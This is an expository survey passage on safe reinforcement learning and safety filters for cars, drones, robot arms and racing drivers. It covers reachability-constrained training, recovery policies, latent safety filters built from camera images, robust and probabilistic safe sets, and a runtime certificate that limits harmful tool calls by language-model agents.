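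With a short look-ahead, the planner steered the unicycle into the obstacle from many starting points. A longer look-ahead again enlarged the safe region. The learned safety value function accepted many more states than the hand-made barrier, and its region was close to that of the long look-ahead. Its initially and endlessly feasible sets were almost identical. Yang and colleagues compared these regions for one starting speed and one heading, so the result covers only a slice of the state space.

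This combination of a learned safety value function and a reward comes from *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The method maximises reward in the recoverable region, while requiring that the policy never fails from there, and minimises the worst future violation everywhere else. The Lagrange multiplier is a network that takes the state as input, so the penalty for a violation can be low where the policy can stay safe and high where it cannot.

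The method is still in use. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) adopts its formulation because otherwise a single starting state from which no policy can stay safe would make the constraint impossible to satisfy. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) learns a safety value function from recorded data for road vehicles in aggressive manoeuvres, where a grid would be too large.

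Learning the boundary from experience has a drawback, which Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026) call the safety paradox in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*. As a policy becomes safer, it fails less often, so the network that estimates the recoverable region has fewer failures to learn from. Its estimates then become less accurate, which can make the policy less safe again.

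### When every action is unsafe

At 15 metres and 20 m/s, the car is outside the viability kernel and every valid fixed set. Both definitions classify all its actions as unsafe, but full braking still cuts the impact speed from 20 to 10 m/s and the crash energy by three quarters. A machine can end up in such a state because of a gust of wind, another driver's mistake or its own poor training, and a policy that has only learned to stay safe may take any action there.

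A fixed penalty gives the policy some guidance, but it can teach the wrong behavior. Discounting reduces the penalty for a later failure, so the policy learns to postpone failure. The car does this by braking, which also makes the crash less severe. A drone with a failing battery might instead learn to stay in the air as long as possible and then drop, even when an immediate forced landing would do less damage.

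Reachability-constrained training minimises the worst future violation, which addresses severity directly, but Ganai and colleagues point out that it may never bring a robot back to safety. Suppose a robot is in a forbidden zone where each step is a violation of 1, and the only way out takes a single step with a violation of 3. The worst violation is 1 if the robot stays and 3 if it leaves, so a policy trained this way stays in the zone forever. The training signal is also weak, because an improvement that leaves the worst violation unchanged does not affect the objective.

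Their alternative minimises the total discounted violation. Staying in the zone then gives a total of 1/(1 − γ), which is more than 3 for any γ above two thirds, so a robot trained with a high enough γ leaves. Ganai and colleagues prove that in any deterministic system, if some policy can get back to the feasible set, then for γ close enough to 1 the optimal policy also gets back, with the smallest possible total violation.

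They also extend the method to random environments, where a state may be neither clearly safe nor clearly doomed. A network estimates the probability φ(x) that the policy will ever violate the constraint from state x, using

φ(x) = max{1 if x is a violation and 0 otherwise, E[φ(next state)]}.

Training then maximises

(1 − φ*(x)) · (expected reward) − φ*(x) · (expected violations),

where φ* is the probability under the safest policy. The policy must also avoid violations with probability 1 − φ*(x). If a drone has a 1 per cent chance of hitting a wall whatever it does, strict recoverability excludes the state altogether. Here the reward keeps 99 per cent of its weight.

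Ganai and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges to a locally optimal policy. They report that it improves on other constrained methods, earning high rewards with few or no violations on simulated robots from the Safety Gym, PyBullet and MuJoCo benchmarks. The algorithm can also handle several constraints at once and give hard ones priority over soft ones.

### A separate recovery policy

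A single network that has to pursue reward and avoid danger may do both badly. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, use two policies. A task policy learns only from the reward, and a recovery policy takes over when a third network, the safety critic, considers the proposed action too risky. The critic estimates the discounted probability of a future violation:

Q(x, u) = c + (1 − c) · γ · E[Q(next state, next action)],

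where c is 1 if the current state is a violation and 0 otherwise. The recovery policy acts whenever Q exceeds a threshold ε, and it learns to make Q as small as possible.

The discount factor limits how far ahead a crash can be and still trigger the recovery policy. With γ = 0.8 and ε = 0.3, the critic gives a crash that is certain to happen in five steps a score of 0.33, which triggers the policy, and one six steps away a score of 0.26, which does not. The car 15 metres from the wall at 20 m/s crashes after ten steps of full braking. Its score is 0.11, so the recovery policy would not take over until well after the last chance to stop. With γ = 0.95 the score would be 0.60, high enough to trigger the recovery policy.

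Before the robot starts its task, the critic and the recovery policy learn from recorded violations. Thananjeyan and colleagues collected these on purpose, for example by driving a simulated robot towards the nearest obstacle. This early training reduces failures during the task. It also partly answers the safety paradox, because the examples of failure no longer need to come from the policy in use. But it only works if someone can stage failures cheaply or already has records of them.

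The task policy also has to learn that some of its proposals never take effect. If it proposes driving into a wall and the recovery policy turns the robot away, training attributes the outcome to the original proposal, as though the recovery policy were part of the environment. Without this relabelling, the robot rarely completed its task.

Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with five earlier safe-learning algorithms in six simulated tasks. They measured successes per violation, and Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times as high as the next best method. On a physical surgical research robot, which had to move its tip to within 2 millimetres of a target without touching obstacles, it scored three times as high, with three runs per method. This measure suits settings where violations can be traded against successes, but it does not show that the method can eliminate violations.

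When the robot had to pull one block from among others without toppling them, it performed much worse without learning from recorded data. Turning off later updates to the critic and recovery policy hurt performance less. A thousand recorded steps worked well, although the main experiments used 20,000. In the same task, a recovery policy that planned with a learned model of the robot's surroundings clearly outperformed one without a model, perhaps because planning made up for errors in the critic.

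In most tasks, the recovery policy was already active when a violation happened. Thananjeyan and colleagues find this encouraging, because the system could call a human at that point. But detecting danger did not prevent these violations, either because the critic detected it too late for the robot to recover or because the recovery policy failed to return the robot to safety when it still could have.

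*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Safe Sets* (Thananjeyan, 2022) contrasts Recovery RL with methods that keep a smaller, more conservative set of states from which the robot has already completed its task. In those methods, the robot may explore outside the set as long as it can approximately maintain its ability to return. Recovery RL starts from a much larger set, based on the estimated probability of failure, and uses the set's boundary to decide when the robot should stop pursuing the task.

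### Counting only the harm a policy causes

Doomed states also disrupt training based on Lagrange multipliers. If one episode in ten starts with the car too close to stop, no policy can bring the number of crashes to zero, so the algorithm keeps raising the penalty for a crash until the reward hardly matters. Engineers can avoid this by starting every episode well inside the viability kernel, but the policy then gets little training near the boundary, where mistakes are most dangerous.

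Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024), in *Do No Harm*, penalise a policy only for violations that it causes. They compare its outcome with that of a default safe policy in the same situation:

harm = max{0, policy's worst violation − max{0, default's worst violation}}.

Let the default policy brake fully and let impact speed measure the violation. For the policy that brakes at half strength from 20 m/s, the results are:

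| Starting distance | Full braking (default) | Half braking | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | Stops | Stops | 0 |
| 30 m | Stops | Hits at 10 m/s | 10 m/s |
| 15 m | Hits at 10 m/s | Hits at 15.8 m/s | 5.8 m/s |
| 5 m | Hits at 17.3 m/s | Hits at 18.7 m/s | 1.4 m/s |

The penalty is largest where the policy misses a chance to stop, and it shrinks as the policy has less influence over the crash. A policy that brakes fully from 15 metres causes no harm, so the constraint can be satisfied from every starting state. With the inner maximum, the policy does not have to keep an unnecessarily large margin just because the default policy would.

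The comparison also has to use the same random events for both policies. Suppose a default policy hits an obstacle at 5 m/s on any road, while the learned policy stops in time on dry roads but hits it at 10 m/s on icy ones. If half the roads are icy, both policies average 5 m/s, so comparing averages would miss that the learned policy hits the obstacle 5 m/s faster on ice. Comparing the policies road by road shows this difference. To do this, the algorithm estimates the conditions the learned policy encountered and simulates the default policy under them.

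Vaskov and colleagues tested this in simulation by driving a rover on a U-shaped track with uncertain grip and by parking a truck with a trailer. They report that their constraints led to safer policies than existing constrained methods did. In both tests, the algorithm could read the random conditions directly from the simulator, which it could not do on a real road.

The idea comes from *Counterfactual harm* (2022), which measures harm against a default action and subtracts it, with an adjustable weight, from the expected benefit. An agent may then cause some harm in return for a larger gain. Vaskov and colleagues instead require the expected harm to be zero, for the same reason that a collision budget has to be zero. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) again weighs harm against benefit. It estimates the harm in each recorded example, lowers the recorded outcome by a matching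 penalty and trains on the adjusted data. In simulations this reduced harm while keeping outcomes fairly high.

How strict a harm constraint is depends on its default policy. If the default braked at only 5 m/s² from 30 metres away, it would hit the wall at 10 m/s. A learned policy that did the same would cause no harm by this measure, although full braking would have prevented the crash. A policy that starts in the viability kernel and causes no harm satisfies the recoverability definition if the default is perfect, but with a weaker default, the constraint rules out failure only from states where the default itself would avoid it.

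## Controllers that act from camera images

Most methods so far assume that the controller knows the state, such as the car's distance and speed, and that someone can write failure as a formula, such as d < 0. A robot that works from camera images may have neither. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) studies a robot arm that handles an open bag of candy. Its two cameras produce 393,216 numbers at every step, but none of them gives the position of any candy inside the bag. It would be extremely hard to write equations for how the soft bag moves or for which states count as a spill, although a person can recognise a spill in a picture.

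Recognising spills is not enough to prevent them. If the arm pulls sharply on the closed end of the bag, the candy will fall out whatever the arm does next, even though the image still shows a full bag. Similarly, a car moving at 20 m/s towards a wall 15 metres away has not yet crashed but cannot stop in time.

### Building a latent safety filter

A *latent safety filter* runs reachability analysis on a compressed version of the images instead of on a hand-written state. Nakamura and colleagues build one in four steps.

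1. They train a world model. An encoder turns the images into a latent state z, and a second network predicts the next z from the current one and the robot's action. For the candy bag they used 1,300 recordings: 1,000 of random movements, 150 of lifts without a spill and 150 of lifts with one.
2. They train a failure classifier. People label the recorded images, and a small network learns a score ℓ(z) that should be positive for safe images and negative for failures. Training penalises safe images that score below a small positive number δ and failures that score above −δ. Without δ, the network could avoid every penalty by giving all images a score of zero.
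3. They run the reachability recursion with ℓ(z) as the margin. Reinforcement learning approximates V and the safest policy, using the discounted form of the recursion. The next z comes from the world model, so the robot does not have to spill any more candy during this stage.
4. They apply the least restrictive filter. The world model predicts where each proposed action leads, and the safety policy takes over unless V is above a threshold there.

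The predicted futures in step 3, which researchers call "imagined", have to stay close to the recorded data because the model's predictions become unreliable elsewhere. In a test with a simulated car, each imagined run started from a recorded image and lasted only 25 steps.

### A car, some blocks and a bag of candy

The simulated car drove at constant speed past a round obstacle, a problem simple enough for a grid solver to find the true viability kernel. The filter received a picture and the car's heading. It wrongly accepted 0.3 per cent of all states and wrongly rejected 2.1 per cent. A similar filter that received the true state instead wrongly accepted 1.1 per cent and wrongly rejected 0.8 per cent. From 250 recoverable starting states, the image-based safety policy avoided the obstacle 240 times and the state-based policy 246 times.

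When the training drives contained no right turns, the filter classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could save the car. This error was cautious, but a world model trained without examples of a particular kind of accident can lead the filter to classify unsafe states as safe. Nakamura and colleagues therefore say that the training data must include some failures.

In a second simulation, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. The comparison included a filter, tested at two thresholds, that used the same kind of risk estimate as Recovery RL. Each method had 50 runs.

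| Filter | Lifted safely | Knocked a block over | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Risk estimate, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Risk estimate, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

On the real arm, the filter first checked a human operator's commands. It overrode a sharp upward pull on the closed end of the bag, slowed sideways movements, and did not interfere when the operator lifted the bag by its open end.

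Nakamura and colleagues then trained a deliberately bad policy. It imitated 100 demonstrations in which a person lifted the bag by the closed end, with the opening sealed to prevent spills. With an open bag and no filter, this policy spilled candy in 11 of 15 runs, often losing about 85 per cent of the contents. With the filter, it spilled candy in 4 of 15 runs. Three of those runs lost a single piece each, and the fourth lost 24 per cent of the contents. A good policy dropped one piece in 15 runs both with and without the filter.

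The filter still worked with bags of other colours and with a black cloth on the table. It failed to prevent spills from bags of plain and peanut M&M's, which are stiffer than the Skittles bag in the training data. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder represented the new bags as similar to the Skittles bag but that the world model could not predict how they would move.

### Is the classifier a fixed safe set?

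A failure classifier accepts a set of images that people chose in advance by labelling examples. A filter that only tried to keep the robot inside this set would be applying the fixed-set definition badly. In one run of the block simulation, V was already negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, but the classifier did not detect a failure until step 28, when they had fallen. Between those steps, the robot was still in the accepted set, but no action could have kept it there. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* notes that the set a classifier accepts is generally not control-invariant.

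The classifier therefore takes the place of the constraint set, which both definitions need, and the recursion is used to find the viability kernel within the set the classifier defines. After training, the latent states with V above the threshold also form a fixed set, stored in a network. Because V is learned, this set only approximates the kernel.

Labelling errors also affect the result. If the labellers overlook candy that rolls behind the bag, the recursion will treat movements that cause such spills as safe. Nakamura and colleagues say the guarantee is only that the robot will try its hardest to avoid failure "in its representation of the world".

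### Earlier and gentler corrections

A filter that switches to the safety policy at the last moment can prevent a spill by stopping the robot from completing its task. A barrier-style filter could correct the robot earlier and more gently, but a yes-or-no classifier doesn't measure how close the robot is to failure. Suppose the braking car's margin were +1 whenever it had not crashed and −1 otherwise. V would then be +1 in every state from which the car can stop, and −1 in all others. A barrier filter limits how fast V may fall, but V would stay at +1 until the car left the kernel.

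*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* uses the same yes-or-no labels but smooths the margin by adding a training penalty that controls the slope of ℓ along straight lines between safe and failed latent states. In a simulated car test, this cut the largest jump in the margin between two steps from an average of 1.2 to 0.17. The paper also proves that a gentler margin limits the steepness of V if the discount factor γ times the largest factor by which one step can spread nearby states apart is below 1. When γ is 0.99, the spreading factor must be below about 1.01, so many systems will not meet the condition.

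Another weakness of the value network is that it normally learns from the safety policy's actions, which may never include grasping the bag, while the filter has to evaluate the task policy's actions. The new method takes half of its imagined runs from each policy. At run time, it samples thousands of actions and chooses the acceptable one most similar to the one the task policy proposes. Checking 7,600 actions took about ten milliseconds.

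The table shows the results for a real arm that had to lift the candy bag, with 60 runs per filter.

| Filter | Spilled | Did not lift the bag | Lifted it without a spill |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching at the last moment | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier-style, yes-or-no margin | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier-style, smoothed margin | 0% | 20% | 80% |

With the switching filter, the robot stalled in every run that would otherwise have ended in a spill. The same may have happened in the earlier candy experiment, which counted spills but did not report how often the filtered bad policy lifted the bag.

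### Showing the robot what to avoid

These filters protect against one kind of failure, and handling a new kind requires retraining V. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets a person specify the failure with a picture, rather than the written description that language-conditioned filters use. Its margin measures how much the current latent state differs from that of the picture, and the failure set contains all states whose similarity to the picture is above a threshold. Conformal calibration sets this threshold from pairs of images that the user considers to show the same failure. During training, any recorded image can serve as the failure to avoid, so a single value network learns to handle many failures.

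In a test with a simulated car, this filter's safety policy avoided failure from 92.4 per cent of recoverable starting states, compared with 90.8 per cent for a filter trained for one fixed obstacle. A filter based on similarity between the world model's raw latent states accepted 48 per cent of unsafe states, while a version with an extra network that learned which similarities matter accepted 8 per cent.

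Agrawal and colleagues tested their filter on a real arm that swept chocolates across a table, comparing it with three fixed filters, each trained to protect a different region. When they supplied a picture of chocolates between two of those regions, their filter detected the danger, but none of the fixed filters did. Their filter works only for images like those in the world model's training data.

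A picture alone does not specify what makes a situation a failure. If it shows chocolates in a corner, the problem could be the corner, the chocolates or the mess. Agrawal and colleagues resolved this ambiguity during training by labelling images as similar when the objects were in similar places. A user who supplies a picture therefore chooses which place to protect, but the designers have already decided that failure depends on location.

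### One filter for several robots

Many robot policies output hand movements, which each robot converts to its own joint angles. The same hand movement can therefore swing one robot's elbow into an obstacle but not another's. In *CrossSafe*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained a single filter for several two-armed robots. The filter's latent state has a separate part for each arm link, containing the link's position, its speed and information about nearby objects, so the same networks can handle arms with different numbers of joints.

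The experiments used five simulated robots. The filter was trained on four and tested on the fifth, with each robot left out in turn. Without a filter, the robots hit an obstacle in 64.1 per cent of episodes. With the filter, the rate fell to 39.8 per cent on robots from the training set and 49.8 per cent on the robot left out. Filters trained on only one robot reduced the rate on the others to 54.4 per cent.

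The average does not reflect the result on a robot called Piper, where the filter that had not trained on that robot raised the collision rate from 51.6 to 56 per cent. Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining collision rates are high and that the filter has no formal guarantee. They also define the margin as an ordinary distance to one obstacle, so the experiment does not show that a learned idea of failure, such as spilling, transfers between robots.

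### When the world model is wrong

If the world model predicts that a dangerous action is harmless, V will be too high and the filter will intervene too late. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, demonstrated this with a simulated car that moved 1.5 times as fast as usual on a slippery patch. The world model's training data did not include the patch, and the model kept predicting the normal speed.

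One existing filter trains several prediction networks and treats disagreement between them as a warning. All of its networks made the same wrong prediction, so the filter found no disagreement and the car crashed. The adaptive filter of Huriot and colleagues also failed, because it only checks whether the value network is consistent with itself. The filter's error score stayed at zero for several steps after the car reached the patch.

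Cao and Bansal measure the world model's error by comparing its prediction with the latent state that the encoder computes from the next real image. This error rose as soon as the car reached the patch. Their filter uses recent errors to set a radius around the next predicted state and judges the action by the lowest V it finds within that radius. Suppose V is 0.5 at the predicted state and falls by 0.2 per unit of distance in the worst direction. The filter then uses 0.3 if the radius is 1 and 0.1 if the radius is 2. If its threshold is 0.15, it intervenes only when the radius is 2.

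Another test used 480 runs of a real arm throwing a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. In one condition, the world model received images ten steps old, a delay of about two thirds of a second. The new filter rescued twice as many failing throws as the next best one. However, it can respond to an error only after detecting it, so it starts each run with a large radius while it has little data. The warning still comes too late if the first large error makes failure unavoidable.

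Another approach is to train the safety policy against an opponent that chooses the worst plausible next latent state, as Seo and Bajcsy (2026) do in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*. This prepares the policy for cases where the same movement can turn out well or badly. For example, when a robot slides a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate, the egg may land properly or flip over, depending on how much oil is on the spatula.

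A small change in a latent state may produce one that matches no physical situation, so it is hard to decide which states are plausible. An opponent free to choose implausible states could make every action look dangerous. Seo and Bajcsy therefore restrict the opponent to predictions close to the world model's own and to latent states that resemble the training data, and they calibrate both limits on recorded runs.

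When wind-like disturbances pushed a simulated car off course, the failure rate was 21.8 per cent with an ordinary latent filter and 2.1 per cent with the new method. A simpler method, which draws ten predictions and uses the worst, failed 3.4 per cent of the time but wrongly classified 16.2 per cent of safe states as unsafe, while the new method misclassified 2.3 per cent. On a real robot arm, the failure rate fell from 44 to 13 per cent.

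### One latent state, one verdict

A filter can make the wrong decision even if the world model predicts every latent state correctly. A car 25 metres from a wall can safely coast for half a second at 10 m/s but not at 20 m/s. If the encoder records the distance but not the speed, both cases have the same latent state. A filter that uses only this state must treat them the same way, so it either allows a crash at 20 m/s or stops the car unnecessarily at 10 m/s.

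The speed may be missing because no encoder can recover it from a single photograph. Even when the encoder receives two successive photographs, which do show the speed, it may discard that information. World models are prone to this because they learn to predict their own next latent state, and they can do that well without encoding details that matter for safety.

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measure how many safe actions a filter has to refuse because it cannot distinguish them from unsafe ones. They group similar latent states and actions into cells, since two recordings almost never have exactly the same latent state. The *overlap* is the share of safe recorded actions that lie in a cell with at least one unsafe action.

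| Cell | Safe actions | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 3 |

A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no unsafe action has to refuse cells B, C and D, because each contains an unsafe action. That means refusing at least five of the ten safe actions, so the lowest possible overlap is 50 per cent. If a better encoder moved the one unsafe action in B to D, this minimum would drop to 20 per cent.

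Mootz and colleagues used this measure to compare three filter designs. In their simulation, a ball had to reach a goal in a U-shaped maze with a block in a random place. The block appeared in the camera images but not in the measurements of the ball's position and speed. The first filter used the latent state of an ordinary world model. The second used a world model that also learned to predict the safety labels. The third had its own encoder, trained only on those labels. They used conformal calibration to set all three filters to accept about 2 per cent of unsafe actions.

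| Filter uses | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Block collisions let through | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary world model | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

The third column of results gives the share of actions accepted among those that were unsafe only because of the block. Without a filter, the ball also reached 72 per cent of the goals it could reach, but 48 per cent of all episodes ended in a collision, compared with about 7 per cent with the separate encoder.

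The ordinary world model had lost almost all information about the block. Mootz and colleagues made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block was, so that the same action was safe in one and unsafe in the other. The first filter classified the action the same way in both scenes of every pair, while the third classified it correctly in both scenes in 86 per cent of pairs. The first filter still met its 2 per cent limit, because most unsafe actions involved walls, and it could use the ball's position to avoid them.

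The overlap depends on how finely the researchers divide the latent space. For the separate encoder, it was 52 to 54 per cent with half as many groups of latent states and 37 per cent with twice as many. The overlap is also not a strict limit on the filters in the table, because their classifiers can separate safe and unsafe actions within a group. Refusals depend on the classifier as well as the encoder. The same kind of classifier refused 26 per cent of safe actions even when it received the true state, more than it refused with the separate encoder. The ranking of the three designs comes from one maze and one type of world model.

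### Staying where the policy works

Some policies learn only from demonstrations, with no examples of failure and no model of how the world responds. *To Do or Not to Do* (Ahmed, Akash and Begum, 2026) defines safety for these policies by where they work. A policy has an *execution guarantee* in a region if, when it starts there, it achieves the highest success rate it can reach, which may be well below 100 per cent.

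They build the region from what the camera on the robot's hand can see. They give each hand position two scores between 0 and 1 and multiply them. The first score falls as the goal moves away from the centre of the image. The second is e^(−D²/2), where D measures how much the view differs from the demonstrations when both are encoded by the policy's own vision network. The second score is 0.61 at D = 1 and 0.01 at D = 3. To score positions the robot has never visited, they reconstruct the scene in 3D and generate the view from each position.

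A recovery controller then changes the policy's actions as little as possible to keep the hand in the region. Ahmed and colleagues assume that the arm can move in any direction, which by Nagumo's condition means the controller can always keep the hand there. They also assume that no new obstacle hides the goal.

The recovery controller raised the success rates of two policies on a real arm that had to pick up a piece of candy and put it in a bin. Over 50 runs each, the rates rose from 60 to 87 per cent and from 70 to 85 per cent. With unfamiliar starting positions, disturbances during the run and extra objects on the table, they rose from 42 to 84 per cent and from 45 to 83 per cent.

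These results support the idea that the policies work better where the view is familiar, although the proof covers less than the name "guarantee" suggests. Nagumo's condition shows that the arm can stay in the region, but not that it will reach the goal, since it could hover in front of the candy forever. The claim that the arm reaches the goal depends on the assumption that the policy succeeds wherever the view is familiar.

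The region is a fixed safe set, but its boundary marks where the policy is competent, and harm can occur inside or outside it. An arm that knocks over a glass while its camera points straight at the candy stays inside the region, while an arm that has stopped in empty space, facing the wrong way, is outside it. If the failure set consisted of states with a broken glass, the first arm would be unsafe under the recoverability definition and the second would be safe.

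## Disturbances, wrong models and people

A car travelling at 20 m/s, 30 metres from a wall, can stop in 20 metres on a dry road but needs 40 if rain halves its braking strength. Its safety value V is 10 metres on the dry road and −10 in the rain, so whether the state is recoverable depends on the road conditions we assume.

The fixed-set definition depends on the road too. The cautious set, d ≥ v²/2, is valid as long as the brakes can deliver 1 m/s², but the dry-road kernel, d ≥ v²/20, requires 10 m/s². The extra distance in the cautious set therefore also protects the car when the model overestimates the braking.

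### Robust safe sets

A *robust* safe set contains the states from which the controller can avoid failure under any disturbance within a stated bound. Solving the disturbance game described earlier gives the largest such set. If the braking strength can be anything from b to 10 m/s², the robust set for the car is d ≥ v²/(2b).

| Weakest braking assumed | Distance required at 20 m/s |
|---|---|
| 10 m/s² | 20 m |
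| 8 m/s² | 25 m |
| 5 m/s² | 40 m |
| 2 m/s² | 100 m |
| 0 | No distance is enough |

A bound that allows for complete brake failure leaves only stationary cars in the safe set. A tighter bound lets the set include moving cars but may be false. Suppose the designers assume the brakes deliver at least 5 m/s², and ice reduces that to 4 m/s². A car that starts braking at 20 m/s, 40 metres from the wall, is on the edge of the robust set and hits the wall at about 9 m/s.

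*Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes*, by Akametalu, Kaynama and colleagues, proves that a robust set still guarantees safety if the true disturbance stays within the assumed bound at the set's edge, even if it exceeds the bound inside. Nagumo's condition likewise applies only at the edge.

### Learning the bound from data

Akametalu and colleagues estimate the disturbance by subtracting the model's predicted motion from the measured motion. They then fit a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that estimates the disturbance at every state, with an uncertainty for each estimate. In their flight tests, they bound the disturbance by the estimate plus or minus two standard deviations, a range that should contain the true value about 95 per cent of the time. The range is wider far from states the machine has visited.

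Recomputing the safe set takes too long to do at every step, so the method does it in batches. Between batches, the filter checks each new measurement against the bound using a reliability margin, which is 1 in the middle of the bound, 0 at its edge and negative outside. If the bound extends 2 m/s² either side of the estimate, a measurement 1.9 m/s² away gives a margin of 0.05. When the margin falls to a threshold (0.1 in the first flight tests), the filter shrinks the safe set to the states where V is at least as high as at the current state.

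This works because the states where V exceeds any given positive level also form a robust set, and these sets are nested. If the filter reacts while the measurement is still within the bound, the machine stays safe as long as the bound holds along at least one contour of V between the original edge and the machine's current state.

One test of the method used a quadrotor whose altitude had to stay between 0.5 and 2.8 metres. The commanded path deliberately went beyond these limits. On the first flight, with a cautious bound on the disturbance, the filter kept the quadrotor within them. The data from that flight produced a larger safe set, which turned out to be too large. Five seconds into the second flight, the measured disturbance approached the edge of the bound and the filter shrank the set. It did so several more times before landing. The quadrotor stayed within its limits, and the new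 data gave a third set, between the first two in size.

In another test, the initial disturbance bound was ten times smaller than the cautious one. A standard reachability filter let the quadrotor hit the ground twice. The adaptive filter detected the error immediately and kept shrinking the set until the quadrotor was near the state with the highest V. The quadrotor stayed there until a new model was ready. The disturbance was outside the bound from the start, so the proof did not cover this case.

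Rai, Meier and Shih (2020), in *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics*, start with a cautious safe set and update it as the robot learns about its dynamics. They report that quadrotors and three-link arms reliably avoided obstacles, even with noise that the model did not include. However, a cautious set is small, and Akametalu and colleagues point out that a small safe set limits where the robot can learn.

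### Capping the chance of failure

A robust set gives a rare disturbance the same weight as a common one. A *probabilistic* safe set contains the states from which a controller can keep the chance of failure within a stated period below a cap. Suppose one road in a hundred is wet and the controller cannot detect which. At 30 metres and 20 m/s, the car is outside the robust set, but full braking fails only 1 per cent of the time, so the state is in the probabilistic set with a 5 per cent cap. A car that gets into this situation on 100 separate roads has a 63 per cent chance of crashing at least once.

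Working with probabilities can make the exact form of a barrier function less important. In a driving simulation in *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (2025), a language model wrote several barrier functions for the same lane-keeping requirement. The car followed the same path with each of them.

The probabilities usually come from data, so they can be wrong too. Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, allow for this in a filter for software agents, which are language models that act by calling tools, such as a command that deletes a file. The state is a short list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent is inside a protected directory. The actions are types of tool call, and failure is an irreversible harmful call. The filter's limit on the chance of harm within k steps is

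H(s, k) = max over permitted actions of max over plausible probabilities of E[H(next state, k − 1)].

The first maximum covers the worst controller that the filter permits, so the limit still holds if someone replaces the language model. The second covers every set of probabilities that the logs cannot rule out. For an action with two possible outcomes and n logged uses, the true chance of harm can exceed the logged frequency by up to

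½ √((2/n) · ln(2R/δ)),

where R is the number of state–action pairs and 1 − δ is the confidence level. With 20 pairs and 95 per cent confidence, 1,000 harmless calls still leave room for a 5.8 per cent chance of harm per call. With 100,000 calls this falls to 0.58 per cent.

The listed facts must include everything that affects what happens next. If the rest of the history can change the probabilities by η, summed over the possible outcomes, the limit rises by up to η/2 per step. For η = 0.01 and a task of 20 steps, the total rise is up to 10 percentage points. Leaving a possible outcome off the list invalidates the guarantee altogether.

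In a file-system test, a filter that treated the logged frequencies as exact certified the agent as safe and then failed because of a hazard missing from the logs. Baheri and Wei's filter stayed within its limit. It also prevented every unsafe outcome in 1,050 episodes with seven controllers, six of them built on language models. The method assumes that the agent can always stop and hand over to a human without causing harm, which a car at 20 m/s cannot do.

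### Other people as disturbances

A safety analysis can also treat another person's actions as the disturbance. Suppose one car follows another, both at 20 m/s, and the one behind can brake at only 5 m/s², so it needs 40 metres to stop. If the car in front may brake at up to 10 m/s², it could stop in 20 metres, so the gap must be at least 20 metres. If the driver in front never brakes harder than 6 m/s², a gap of 6.7 metres is enough. Engineers can measure how hard a car can brake, but they have to guess how hard its driver will brake.

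The cautious choice is to guard against everything that is physically possible. In *Human-AI Safety*, Andrea Bajcsy and Jaime Fisac give the example of aircraft collision avoidance, where the analysis covers every manoeuvre within each aircraft's limits on thrust and angle of attack. On a two-lane road, a filter designed this way would never let a car pass oncoming traffic, because an oncoming driver could swerve across the centre line too late for any reaction to prevent a collision.

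Researchers therefore narrow the range of actions the analysis must cover. They write rules for how people behave, assume that people plan towards goals, or learn from recorded behaviour. Bajcsy and Fisac consider it an open problem to do this in a way that works across many situations.

Lidard and colleagues (2025) describe two further approaches in *Safety with Agency*. One adjusts the assumed range while the robot is running, according to how uncertain the robot is about the person. The other keeps the filter but makes the planner anticipate its interventions. If an unlikely human action would force the filter to intervene abruptly, the planner chooses a different path early.

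### A filter for racing drivers

Oh and colleagues tested a filter that corrects a human driver's own steering, throttle and braking. They trained a network for over three weeks in the racing simulator Assetto Corsa to estimate Q(x, u), the safety value of taking action u in state x. Failure meant leaving the track or touching another car. The filter picks the action closest to the driver's that satisfies

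Q(x, u) ≥ 0.7 · V(x),

so one step can use up at most 30 per cent of the remaining safety value. This is a barrier inequality, but it does not require a model of the car. When the filter searched the whole range of actions, errors in the network made it less safe, so it considers only mixtures of the driver's action and the fallback policy's.

In the study, 83 people drove a simulated Silverstone circuit with one slower opponent. One group had the new filter, another had a filter that used the same network but took over only at the last moment, and a third had no filter. Everyone drove for five minutes without help, then ten minutes with their group's filter, if it had one, and then another five without. The researchers told all three groups that they might receive assistance in the middle session, which helped control for a placebo effect.

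Drivers with the new filter had almost no failures, significantly fewer than unassisted drivers. The new filter and the last-moment filter did not differ significantly in safety. The new filter intervened during 30.3 per cent of the session, compared with 19.7 per cent for the last-moment filter, but it changed the driver's inputs much less. Its drivers felt more in control, found the drive smoother and were more satisfied than drivers with the last-moment filter. They were also more satisfied than unassisted drivers.

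Oh and colleagues conclude that the new filter does not reduce drivers' sense of control compared with having no filter. Unassisted drivers gave higher ratings, but the difference was not statistically significant. With 25 to 29 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest reduction.

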